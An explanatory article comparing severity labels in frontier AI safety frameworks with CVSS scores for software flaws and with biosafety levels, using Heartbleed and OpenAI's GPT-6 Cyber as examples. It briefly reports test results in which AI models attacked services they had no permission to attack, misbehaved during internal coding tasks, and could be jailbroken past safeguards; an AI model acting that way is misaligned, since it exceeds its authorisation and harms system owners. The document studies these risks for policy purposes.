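# How consistently frontier AI developers describe the severity of dangerous capabilities

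## What do AI developers publish about dangerous capabilities, and what is being graded?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They publish the results and grade them using terms such as High, Critical and "low risk". Each company defines these terms for itself. Computer security specialists have long graded software flaws in nearly the same terms, and both sets of terms now appear in the same documents.

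OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) introduced a model that finds and tests software weaknesses for security researchers. It brought together two kinds of severity rating, one for the model's capabilities and one for the flaws the model helped find. OpenAI classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity, as The Hacker News reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), and credited it with helping to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed those flaws as high severity, according to the summary of OpenAI's claims in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

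OpenAI's Critical rating describes what a model could do, given tools and access, to software in general, including software nobody has yet tried it on, whereas Mozilla's High rating describes what an attacker could do through one flaw in one program to people who have not installed the fix. The two ratings also belong to different scales. Mozilla fixed 167 flaws in Firefox 159, released in October, and rated 108 of them High, 52 Moderate, 7 Low and none Critical, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). High is the second-highest of Mozilla's four levels but the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, and OpenAI's previous security model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

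The Hacker News article calls both a model and a software flaw "critical", but the two ratings come from unrelated scales. The flaw is in Brotli, a data-compression library, and scores 9.2 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10 and a matching word, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage follows.

The flaws a model finds are evidence for its rating, but no number of High flaws makes a model Critical. A patch removes a flaw from every updated browser, but the model can still find others. The two scales are connected, though, because how severe a flaw looks depends partly on what anyone has managed to do with it, and a stronger model can do more. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber showed 30 known Firefox issues to be more severe than previously reported.

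### Frameworks, system cards and announcements

OpenAI's Critical level comes from its Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, a developer's standing policy that defines dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. These levels, set before any model reaches them, are called capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The dangers they most often covered were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

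The developer's own staff write the framework and are its most important readers, because they use it to decide whether they may release a model and with what protection. Regulators now read it too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The passage of the California law that METR quotes covers thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so each company still chooses and names its own levels.

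The severity level a developer assigns can affect how it releases a model and how it handles the model internally. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model from which it later made GPT-6 Cyber, after determining that Astra's cyber abilities could reach Critical, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When the company released Astra that September, it gave only certain partners access to the most advanced cyber functions, according to Fortune (2026). The rating also had consequences inside the company, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at Critical even while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything it does internally.

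A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model. It applies the framework to that model and covers its abilities, test results, safeguards and risks. In the card for GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, OpenAI describes the document as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before release. System cards also cover topics other than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has chapters on health advice, false statements the model makes up, and the treatment of users under 18.

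Most people who read system cards work outside the company that published them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether the promised safeguards exist. A hospital deciding whether to let a model into its network, for example, needs this information. But the paper argues that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets an outsider know whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. It calls for independent auditors with access to the confidential record. Until such audits are routine, outsiders often have to trust the severity label and a summary of the evidence, so the choice of label matters more than it would if they could redo the test.

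Developers write announcements for customers, who decide whether to buy or apply for access, and for journalists, who decide what the story is. OpenAI filed its GPT-6 Cyber announcement under Product, Security and Safety, and placed an invitation to join Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals, next to the link to the system card. The kinds of document overlap. OpenAI opens Astra's system card with the same text it posted as a public safety overview on the day of release, so a sentence written for specialists can appear unchanged in a newspaper.

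### Six things one word can grade

A severity label in any of these documents may be grading any of at least six things. The threshold wording in this list comes from the policies METR compared.

- The model's ability: OpenAI states that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.
- Its uplift, meaning how much further it takes a person towards a harmful goal than the tools they already have: OpenAI's High for biology and chemistry requires meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021.
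- The size of the possible harm, which is severity in the strict sense: Meta separates medium-impact from high-impact biological weapons.
- The likelihood of the harm: a developer might put the chance that criminals use its model in a major attack next year at one in a thousand.
- The strength of the safeguards: OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.
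- The residual risk, which remains after the safeguards: OpenAI says it fitted GPT-5.6 with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

The example for likelihood is invented. The biological-weapons thresholds that METR quotes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft define what a model can do or whom it can help, and none of them contains a probability. A label such as "Critical" therefore does not mean "this will probably happen".

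Uplift needs more care than the others because it depends on which existing tools, models or knowledge are chosen as the baseline. Suppose novices attempting a harmless ten-step laboratory exercise complete two steps with the tools of 2021, six with today's search engines and free chatbots, and seven with a new model. The new model's uplift is five steps against the 2021 baseline and one step against today's tools, and a developer could honestly report either. Developers' policies use different baselines. OpenAI uses 2021, as above, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, in the wording METR quotes, which seems closer to a comparison with everything else available. Uplift tends to grow with each generation of models if the baseline is fixed, but if the baseline moves, a company can release a strong model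 and report very little uplift because other strong models are already available.

Capabilities and safeguards are easier to tell apart in principle, but developers measure them under different conditions. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it tests capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound, and safety behaviour at the lowest setting, because most people use the model that way. Each choice suits its purpose, but because the results come from different settings, readers cannot simply subtract one from the other to get the remaining risk.

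GPT-6 Cyber is better at attacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but much less likely to attack services it has no permission to attack. The Hacker News reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In a separate test without OpenAI's usual safety prompts, it attacked off-limits services in 0.07% of cases, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The Critical rating is based only on the model's ability to attack.

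Some of the confusion comes from whether developers apply a label such as "critical" to capability or to risk. OpenAI has a Critical capability threshold. Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical risk levels, and Meta has a critical risk threshold, although both companies are grading mainly what the model can do or how much it helps. Microsoft's Low level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes a model that "does not respond" to queries about such attacks. A model may fail to respond because it does not know the answer or because its developer trained it to refuse. The wording that METR quotes covers both cases, but the difference matters if someone finds a jailbreak, which could make the second model answer.

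Even the word "severity" can change meaning within a page. OpenAI reports that Astra, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, drew about half as many flags for "higher-severity" misbehaviour as its predecessor. Later on the page, OpenAI refers to "high-severity scenarios" in conversations with users. The company's overview doesn't include a scale for either phrase or an explanation of how they relate to the term "Critical" at the top of the page.

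### How one model can be both Critical and low risk

Inherent risk is the risk a model poses before its developer applies safeguards. It can differ greatly from residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

A developer has a model called Heron. With its safeguards switched off, Heron breaks into nine of ten well-defended test networks without human help, so the developer's framework grades its cyber capability Critical. The developer estimates that a major attack with Heron would cost $1 billion, and that releasing it openly without safeguards would create a one in twenty chance of such an attack each year. It therefore gives Heron only to forty vetted security firms, records every session, and blocks work on systems the firms do not own. It estimates that these measures reduce the yearly chance to one in ten thousand, which lowers the expected loss from $50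 million a year to $100,000. Heron's system card can therefore truthfully contain both "Critical cyber capability" and "low risk of serious harm".

A weaker hypothetical model, Wren, falls below every threshold, and its developer puts it online for anyone to download. An attack with Wren would cause only $10 million in losses, but the chance of one is one in ten each year. The expected loss is $1 million a year, ten times Heron's. Wren therefore ranks higher by residual risk, even though Heron has the more severe label.

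Both rankings are valid, because Heron's low figure holds only while its safeguards work. If someone steals the model's files, or a user finds a jailbreak that gets past the blocking, the chance of an attack rises back towards one in twenty, and the Critical label would have been the better warning. This is a decent reason for developers to grade ability separately and to publish the grade even when they think they have the risk under control. OpenAI does roughly this for Astra by describing the ability in plain words and then the protections it strengthened in response. Readers can misunderstand the label when it is repeated without that explanation.

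The first question is whether severity terms mean the same thing across developers, across years, and between AI and the older scales that use the same words. The second is whether readers come away with an accurate idea of the danger. The answers may differ, because developers could agree on definitions and still mislead readers who never look them up.

News coverage of OpenAI's models has described their severity inconsistently. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra was delayed after it "reached critical hacking abilities", without explaining that "critical" was a rating on the company's own scale. In September, Axios wrote that the abilities "could reach" the threshold when OpenAI slowed the release, a weaker claim about the same event. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026)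 used "high-severity" for the Firefox flaws and left out GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating. It explained instead that the model's Linux exploits could give an attacker with ordinary access full control of a machine, and that OpenAI was restricting access for fear of misuse. Its readers may have understood the danger better than people who saw only the label.

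## How does CVSS turn a software flaw into a severity word?

The Brotli flaw's 9.2 came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has public rules that anyone can follow with a calculator. The system belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams around the world. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, a formula turns the answers into a score, and the score falls into a named band. A score of 0.0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical. The arithmetic is easiest to see in version 3.1, the predecessor of the current version 4.0.

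### The eight base metrics

The questions, called base metrics, cover the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across organisations. Four measure how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and three measure the damage. The eighth, Scope, shows whether the damage spreads past the security boundary of the faulty component, as it would if an attacker broke out of a sealed-off program into the computer running it.

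Heartbleed is a famous flaw that is simple enough to use as a worked example. It affected OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, and became public on 7 April 2014. OpenSSL uses "heartbeat" messages to check that a connection is alive. An attacker could send a malformed one, and the server would reply with whatever was in the neighbouring part of its memory, which sometimes included its private encryption keys.

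| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Values and constants in v3.1 | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | Low |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 | None |
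| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something first | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | None |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | High |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | None |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | None |

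Analysts write these answers as a line of abbreviations called a vector. Heartbleed's is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N.

FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target system well, so the difficulty of finding it doesn't affect the score. OpenAI's Critical rating, by contrast, depends partly on a model's ability to find unknown flaws. A model could get much better at finding them without changing any CVSS base score.

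### From the answers to 7.5

Where Scope is Unchanged, the formula has two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The score is the sum of the impact and exploitability sub-scores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, so is the score. If Scope is Changed, the impact formula is slightly different, the constants for Privileges Required are higher, and the analyst multiplies the sum by 1.08 before capping and rounding it.

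For Heartbleed, only confidentiality contributes to the impact, so the bracketed term is 0.56 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887, the highest value the formula allows. The total is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, a High rating.

A different answer to one question would have changed Heartbleed's severity word. If the flaw had worked only after a victim clicked on something, its exploitability would have fallen to 2.835 and its score to 6.5, which is Medium. If the analyst had instead marked Integrity as High, reasoning that someone holding a server's private keys can go on to alter its data, the score would have been 9.1, which is Critical.

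The second line of reasoning has some merit, since NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the entry for Heartbleed in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that stolen keys and passwords could enable further attacks. But FIRST wants analysts to count only the direct and predictable result of an exploit, and to stop at an outcome they are confident an attacker can reach. A score can therefore rise when somebody demonstrates a worse outcome. OpenAI's claim about the 30 known Firefox issues follows similar reasoning, although it concerns Mozilla's scale and not CVSS.

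The same score can also cover very different kinds of damage. Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability share the same constants, so a flaw that leaks nothing but lets anyone on the internet take a server offline also scores 7.5. A bank would probably care a great deal which of the two flaws it had, but both get the same score and severity word, and only the vector shows the difference.

The constants in the CVSS formula were chosen to apply experts' judgements of severity consistently. According to FIRST, its working group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted them into low, medium, high and critical. After fixing the numerical range for each word, the group worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched its judgements. Correcting the score for one combination of metric values made others less accurate, so the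 group accepted errors of up to half a point. A combination that the experts considered High can therefore score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, which includes the top of Medium and the bottom of Critical.

### The same flaw under three versions

Heartbleed's description has stayed the same since 2014, but its score depends on the version of CVSS used. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a base score of 5.0 under version 2, which is Medium, and 7.5 under version 3, which is High. The security company Mend.io, in *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), gives it 8.7 under version 4.0, which is also High but 0.3 below Critical. NIST has not assigned a version 4.0 score.

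NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* puts Medium at 4.0 to 6.9 for both version 2 and version 3, so Heartbleed's change from Medium to High came from the questions and the formula. The confidentiality question probably accounts for most of it. Version 2 offered the grades None, Partial and Complete, and NIST's analysts chose Partial, explaining in a note on the record that Heartbleed "does not allow unrestricted access to memory on the targeted host". Version 3.1 allows a grade of High even when the attacker gets only some of the restricted information, provided the loss is direct and serious. One of FIRST's examples, the theft of a web server's private encryption keys, resembles the Heartbleed case.

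Version 2 had no Critical band, and its High band ran from 7.0 to 10.0, so "High" in an advisory from 2013 covers a different range from "High" in one from 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US civilian agencies, had to account for both versions in its 2019 patching order. According to CISA's *BOD 19-02*, its scanners used the newest version 3 score available for a flaw. They used version 2 scores only where there was no version 3 score, and then treated only a 10.0 as Critical. A flaw scored 9.3 was therefore High under version 2 but Critical under version 3, which halved the deadline for fixing it.

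FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, keeps the five words and their bands but changes much of what lies underneath:

- A new base metric, Attack Requirements, separates conditions that happen to exist on the target, such as a matter of timing, from defences that somebody built to stop attacks. Attack Complexity now covers only the defences.
- User Interaction has three values. A victim who merely opens a booby-trapped web page is Passive, and one who has to import a file or dismiss a warning is Active.
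- Scope is gone. Analysts grade the damage to the vulnerable system and the damage to other systems separately.
- Analysts can record possible injury to people, and suppliers can add optional information, such as how hard the flaw is to fix, that has no effect on the score.

FIRST also replaced the formula with a lookup table. Version 4.0 has about 15 million possible combinations of answers, which the working group sorted into 270 sets of comparable severity. Experts compared examples from the sets, the group used their comparisons to rank all 270 from least to most severe, and experts then decided where in the ranking each severity word should begin. The table gives each set a score, with small adjustments for differences within the set. Scores are harder to calculate by hand than before, but the new method makes it clearer that they record expert judgement.

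The injury option uses an unrelated industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, in which "Critical" means one death and "Catastrophic" means several. The CVSS specification therefore contains two definitions of "Critical".

### Do two analysts give the same score?

The published formula always produces the same score from the same answers, but two people may answer differently. Wunder and colleagues tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), using an online survey in which 196 CVSS users scored common types of vulnerability. The users disagreed on particular metrics even for some of the most familiar flaws, including the top three on a well-known 2022 list of dangerous software weaknesses: writing outside the bounds of memory, cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page that other people open) and SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query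 through an input field).

The researchers later asked 59 of the participants to score the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave a different severity rating from their earlier one. Because many users are inconsistent in their own ratings, rival schools of thought don't explain their disagreement with each other. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful.

A disagreement over one answer could move Heartbleed down to Medium or up to Critical, but a flaw whose score is in the middle of a band can keep the same severity word despite a small disagreement. Version 4.0 may help because it settles some cases that were easy to argue about. FIRST now lists most stored cross-site scripting, where the malicious code sits on the website waiting for visitors, as Passive interaction. It gives the reflected kind, where the victim submits the code in a crafted request, as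 an example of Active. Such examples should narrow the range of answers, but each covers only one type of flaw.

### Why a severe flaw may not be a risky one

Risk depends on likelihood as well as severity, and FIRST acknowledges that the base score reflects very little about likelihood. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case, and FIRST advises organisations to add two groups of metrics, one for how the flaw's circumstances have changed over time and one for their own systems. Usually only the base score is published, because the other metrics depend on the date and the user.

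These extra metrics can change a score so much that two organisations running the same vulnerable version of OpenSSL, both using CVSS correctly, rate Heartbleed's severity differently. A hospital, for which a leak of patient records would be catastrophic, sets its confidentiality requirement to High, which raises the version 3.1 score from 7.5 to 9.3, or Critical. A public weather service with nothing secret on the server sets the requirement to Low, which reduces the score to 5.7, or Medium.

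Evidence of real attacks has much less influence. In version 3.1, the analyst multiplies the base score by 1 if attackers have reliable, automated tools for exploiting the flaw, and by 0.91 if the exploit exists only in theory. Heartbleed would score 7.5 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. That happens to cross the line between High and Medium, but 0.6 seems a small gap between a theoretical exploit and a worm that is already spreading. Because the largest multiplier is 1, evidence of attacks can never raise a flaw's score above its base score.

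Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, tested whether high CVSS scores identify the flaws that attackers use. They borrowed the case-control method from early research on smoking and lung cancer, comparing vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones they had not, to see which features were more common in the exploited group. Fixing flaws because they had a high CVSS score reduced risk about as much as choosing flaws at random. Published code demonstrating an attack was a much better sign of danger, and the sale of an exploit on the black market was the best of those they tested. The study used version 2 scores, so its figures don't carry over directly to later versions, but the underlying problem remains because the base metrics still don't cover what attackers want or are doing.

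Defenders have two main ways of filling this gap. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, is a statistical model that estimates each day the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CVELogic's *CVE-2014-0160* lists an EPSS score of 94.45% for Heartbleed in September 2025, more than eleven years after the fix came out. A flaw in an obscure program with the same CVSS score, 7.5, might have an EPSS score below 1%. But EPSS does not estimate damage, as CVSS does. It also cannot account for whether a given organisation has put the vulnerable machine on the internet.

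The other approach, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree instead of a number. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* lists the usual questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much it could harm the organisation's mission and people's well-being. The answers lead to an instruction such as Track, Attend or Act, which an organisation can disagree with but is unlikely to mistake for a measurement.

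### How the US government stopped patching by severity

CISA has now moved federal agencies from rules based on CVSS severity ratings to rules based on known exploitation. Under BOD 19-02, agencies had 15 days to fix a vulnerability rated Critical on a system reachable from the internet, and 30 days to fix one rated High. While that order was still in force, CISA conceded in its guidance that the base score alone was "insufficient to drive prioritization", and in 2021 it issued a separate order, BOD 22-01, requiring agencies to fix flaws from a catalogue of those that attackers were known to have exploited.

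On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both orders with *BOD 26-04* (2026), as Toulas (2026) reported in *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*. The deadline now depends on four factors, none of which is a CVSS score: whether the vulnerable machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

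CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that helped to develop SSVC, lists the outcomes for all sixteen combinations of answers in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. The most urgent combinations require a fix within three days and a check for signs that an intruder has already been in. For the least urgent, the fix can wait until the next major upgrade of the machine.

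GCVE (2014), a public vulnerability record that carries CISA's assessments, marks Heartbleed as actively exploited, automatable and partial in its impact, and lists it in the catalogue. Under the new rules, it therefore has a deadline of three days on a public website. A flaw with a CVSS score of Critical on a similar public machine would have 14 days if it gave an attacker total control but was not known to have been exploited and could not be automated. On an internal network, the same flaw could wait for the next upgrade, however high its score. The severity rule in BOD 19-02 gave the Critical flaw the shorter deadline, 15 days compared with 30 for Heartbleed, although the 2021 order could bring Heartbleed's date forward.

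CISA's main argument for the change is that defenders have limited time and AI may shorten the period between a patch's release and the first attacks. The new tree does concentrate effort, with HIPAA Journal reporting that only 1% of vulnerabilities at one large civilian agency fell into the three-day category. It is less clear whether agencies can answer the tree's questions. CISA states that it publishes three of the four answers for every catalogued vulnerability, leaving agencies to work out only which machines are exposed. But the security company VulnCheck found that just 45.8% of vulnerabilities had this information. Staff would have to assess the rest by hand, presumably with some of the same disagreements Wunder and colleagues found in CVSS. According to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, agencies must start working to the new deadlines by 7 December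 2026.

None of this makes CVSS wrong, because FIRST never offered the base score as a patching schedule, and an organisation still needs to know how bad an attack would be. But even with the definitions freely available, the US government spent years basing patching deadlines on severity words that were defined more narrowly.

### What AI developers could take from it

Developers who want their severity labels to be comparable could still learn a lot from CVSS. Its metrics are public, and each has a written definition with examples. As a condition of use, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it. A reader who thinks 7.5 is too low for Heartbleed can look at the vector, find I:N (no integrity impact), and dispute that one answer. A label like "Critical cyber capability" has no equivalent vector, so a sceptical reader of a system card has to guess which test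 results determined it.

Each CVSS score is also labelled with its version, so readers could tell that Heartbleed's move from Medium to High didn't mean the flaw had got worse. Under version 4.0, publishers are also asked to show which groups of metrics they used. A score from the base metrics alone is labelled CVSS-B, and one that also includes threats and the user's own environment is labelled CVSS-BTE. This distinction is close to the one between inherent and residual risk, and Heron's developer could use something like it to show whether "low risk" describes the model alone or the model plus its safeguards.

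One advantage of CVSS is that it is partly independent of the companies whose software is scored. FIRST controls the scale, so a software company cannot redefine Critical when its own product has a serious flaw, whereas an AI developer that writes its own safety framework can revise its thresholds. But FIRST does not score the flaws. The organisation that maintains the vulnerable product, or a third party acting for it, usually provides the base score, and a software company has an interest in a lower number. NIST or a customer can check that score by scoring the same flaw and publishing a competing vector.

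Software flaws are also easier to score than AI capabilities. The CVSS working group could draw on many real vulnerabilities when it tuned the formula, and an analyst can usually rerun an exploit to see what it does. AI developers have far fewer models to rank, a model's abilities vary with the tools and prompts a tester gives it, and nobody can test a claim about biological weapons by letting a novice build one. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks and OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, both borrow from CVSS, but they grade something closer to a software flaw than to a model's general ability. Scoring the ability itself to one decimal place would probably be false precision, but developers could publish the list of questions and their answer to each without such a score.

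## What do biosafety levels grade, and what did AI safety levels borrow from them?

Biosafety levels (BSLs) grade the precautions a laboratory takes for a particular piece of work. Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after them. People often talk as if BSLs graded the organisms themselves, and the same confusion has affected AI Safety Levels.

### The four levels

The US definitions come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish as advice rather than regulation. The agencies want laboratories to start from the work they plan to do, because no single document could cover every combination of risks and remedies.

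Each biosafety level adds to the precautions of the one below. Oregon State University's *BSL-1 vs BSL-2 Requirements (BMBL 6th Edition)* (2026) compares the lowest two levels, and North Dakota State University's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents* covers all four under the previous BMBL edition. UMass Lowell's *Biosafety Level 1 (BSL-1)* gives *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, as an example of a BSL-1 agent. Labster's teaching page *Summary of biosafety level* places hepatitis B at BSL-2, tuberculosis at BSL-3 and Ebola at BSL-4.

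| Level | Work it suits | Main precautions | Typical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not make healthy adults ill | Open bench and a sink, coats and gloves, no eating or drinking | *E. coli* K-12 |
| BSL-2 | Agents of human disease that enter through cuts, the mouth or the eyes | Restricted access during work, warning signs, rules for needles and blades, safety cabinets for anything that splashes or sprays | Hepatitis B virus |
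| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when someone inhales them | All open work in safety cabinets, double self-closing doors, air that flows into the room and does not recirculate | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* |
| BSL-4 | Agents that pose a high risk of lethal disease, usually without a treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out, a separate building or isolated zone | Ebola virus |

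A safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne droplets away from the worker and filters the air it gives off.

Biosafety levels reflect how a pathogen spreads as well as how severe the disease is. Hepatitis B can kill, but it spreads through blood and body fluids, so handling needles and splashes carefully removes most of the risk. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so a laboratory that grows it also has to control the air.

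### Risk groups grade the organism

NIH uses a separate scale to sort the organisms themselves into four risk groups. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* reproduces it. Risk group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable. Risk group 4 agents, such as Lassa virus, cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment.

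Risk groups therefore come closer than biosafety levels to grading severity, although they also depend on what medicine can prevent or treat. Strains of one species can be in different groups. Junin virus is in risk group 4, but the list UCLA publishes makes an exception for the weakened strain used as a vaccine, which NIH puts in risk group 2.

Risk groups and biosafety levels both run from 1 to 4, and a higher risk group often means a higher biosafety level. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* says the levels "correlate with but do not equate to" the groups. For example, *Orientia tsutsugamushi*, the bacterium that causes scrub typhus, is in risk group 3, but the recommended biosafety level depends on the procedure. According to *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research*, the fifth edition of the US manual recommended BSL-2 for procedures that do not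 grow the bacterium, such as blood tests and the staining of smears. It recommended BSL-3 for everything else, including growing the bacterium in eggs or cell cultures and dissecting infected animals.

The difference comes from how much of the organism is present and how easily it can reach someone. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (2026) makes the same point with tuberculosis. A sealed culture exposes nobody, but breaking up a concentrated pellet of the bacteria with ultrasound can release them into the air. The trade magazine Lab Manager describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of a risk assessment rather than something attached to the agent itself.

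### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) organised its *Laboratory biosafety manual* around risk groups and biosafety levels for decades. It stopped doing so in the fourth edition (2020) because too many laboratories had come to believe that an agent's risk group determined the laboratory's biosafety level.

Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues explained the problem in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, which came out while several of them were revising the new edition. The shared numbering led laboratories to assume that all work with a risk group 3 agent had to take place at BSL-3, so they often skipped the risk assessment.

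Laboratories typically handled agents such as Ebola only in high-containment facilities, whatever the procedure, which was expensive. But modern molecular tests do not require growing the virus, and they carry much less risk of exposure than older methods that do. Poorer countries still tried to build high-containment laboratories that they could not afford to run, sometimes at the expense of ordinary ones. Kojima and colleagues argue that the best-engineered laboratory is only as good as its least competent worker. A review of recent laboratory infections had traced most of them to human factors, such as misused protective equipment and poor training, rather than engineering failures.

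Under the new manual, a laboratory looks at the agent, the procedure, the equipment and the skill of its staff. It then estimates how likely an accident is and how bad the consequences would be. WHO separates "initial risk" from "residual risk", much as inherent and residual risk differ for an AI model. The assessment points to one of three sets of measures:

- Core requirements are the minimum for all laboratories and cover good technique, training and basic equipment.
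- Heightened control measures apply where the core requirements cannot bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
- Maximum containment is for work with very high risks, especially where a release could be catastrophic.

These three tiers are arguably still biosafety levels without the numbers. The main difference is in the middle tier, where a laboratory can add a safety cabinet or a respirator without adopting the rest of the BSL-3 requirements.

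Some of the best arguments for the numbers come from WHO's side. WHO concedes that the old classification may be a "logical starting point", and Kojima and colleagues accept that risk groups may be useful to national regulators. They also acknowledge that WHO's earlier editions had to be more prescriptive because many laboratories did not regularly assess their own risks. A laboratory without anyone qualified to assess its risks is probably safer with a fixed rule, even one that makes it spend too much. A builder or a visiting scientist can also act on "BSL-3" without reading the assessment behind it.

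The US manual keeps the four levels but has laboratories choose one at the end of the process. According to Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022), they first assess the hazards of the agent, then those of the procedure. The eight-step framework also keeps the numbers and bases them on the procedure, which is meant to lead different assessors to the same answer. That seems a better compromise than either extreme, though a single number can't describe every case. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections*, for example, proposes that researchers do some early culture work in a BSL-2 laboratory while wearing the protective equipment for a risk group 3 agent.

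### How Anthropic borrowed the levels

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It based them loosely on biosafety levels, so that more dangerous models would need stricter precautions. But in that version "ASL-3" could refer either to a model or to the safeguards the model needed, whereas biosafety rates pathogens by risk group and precautions by biosafety level.

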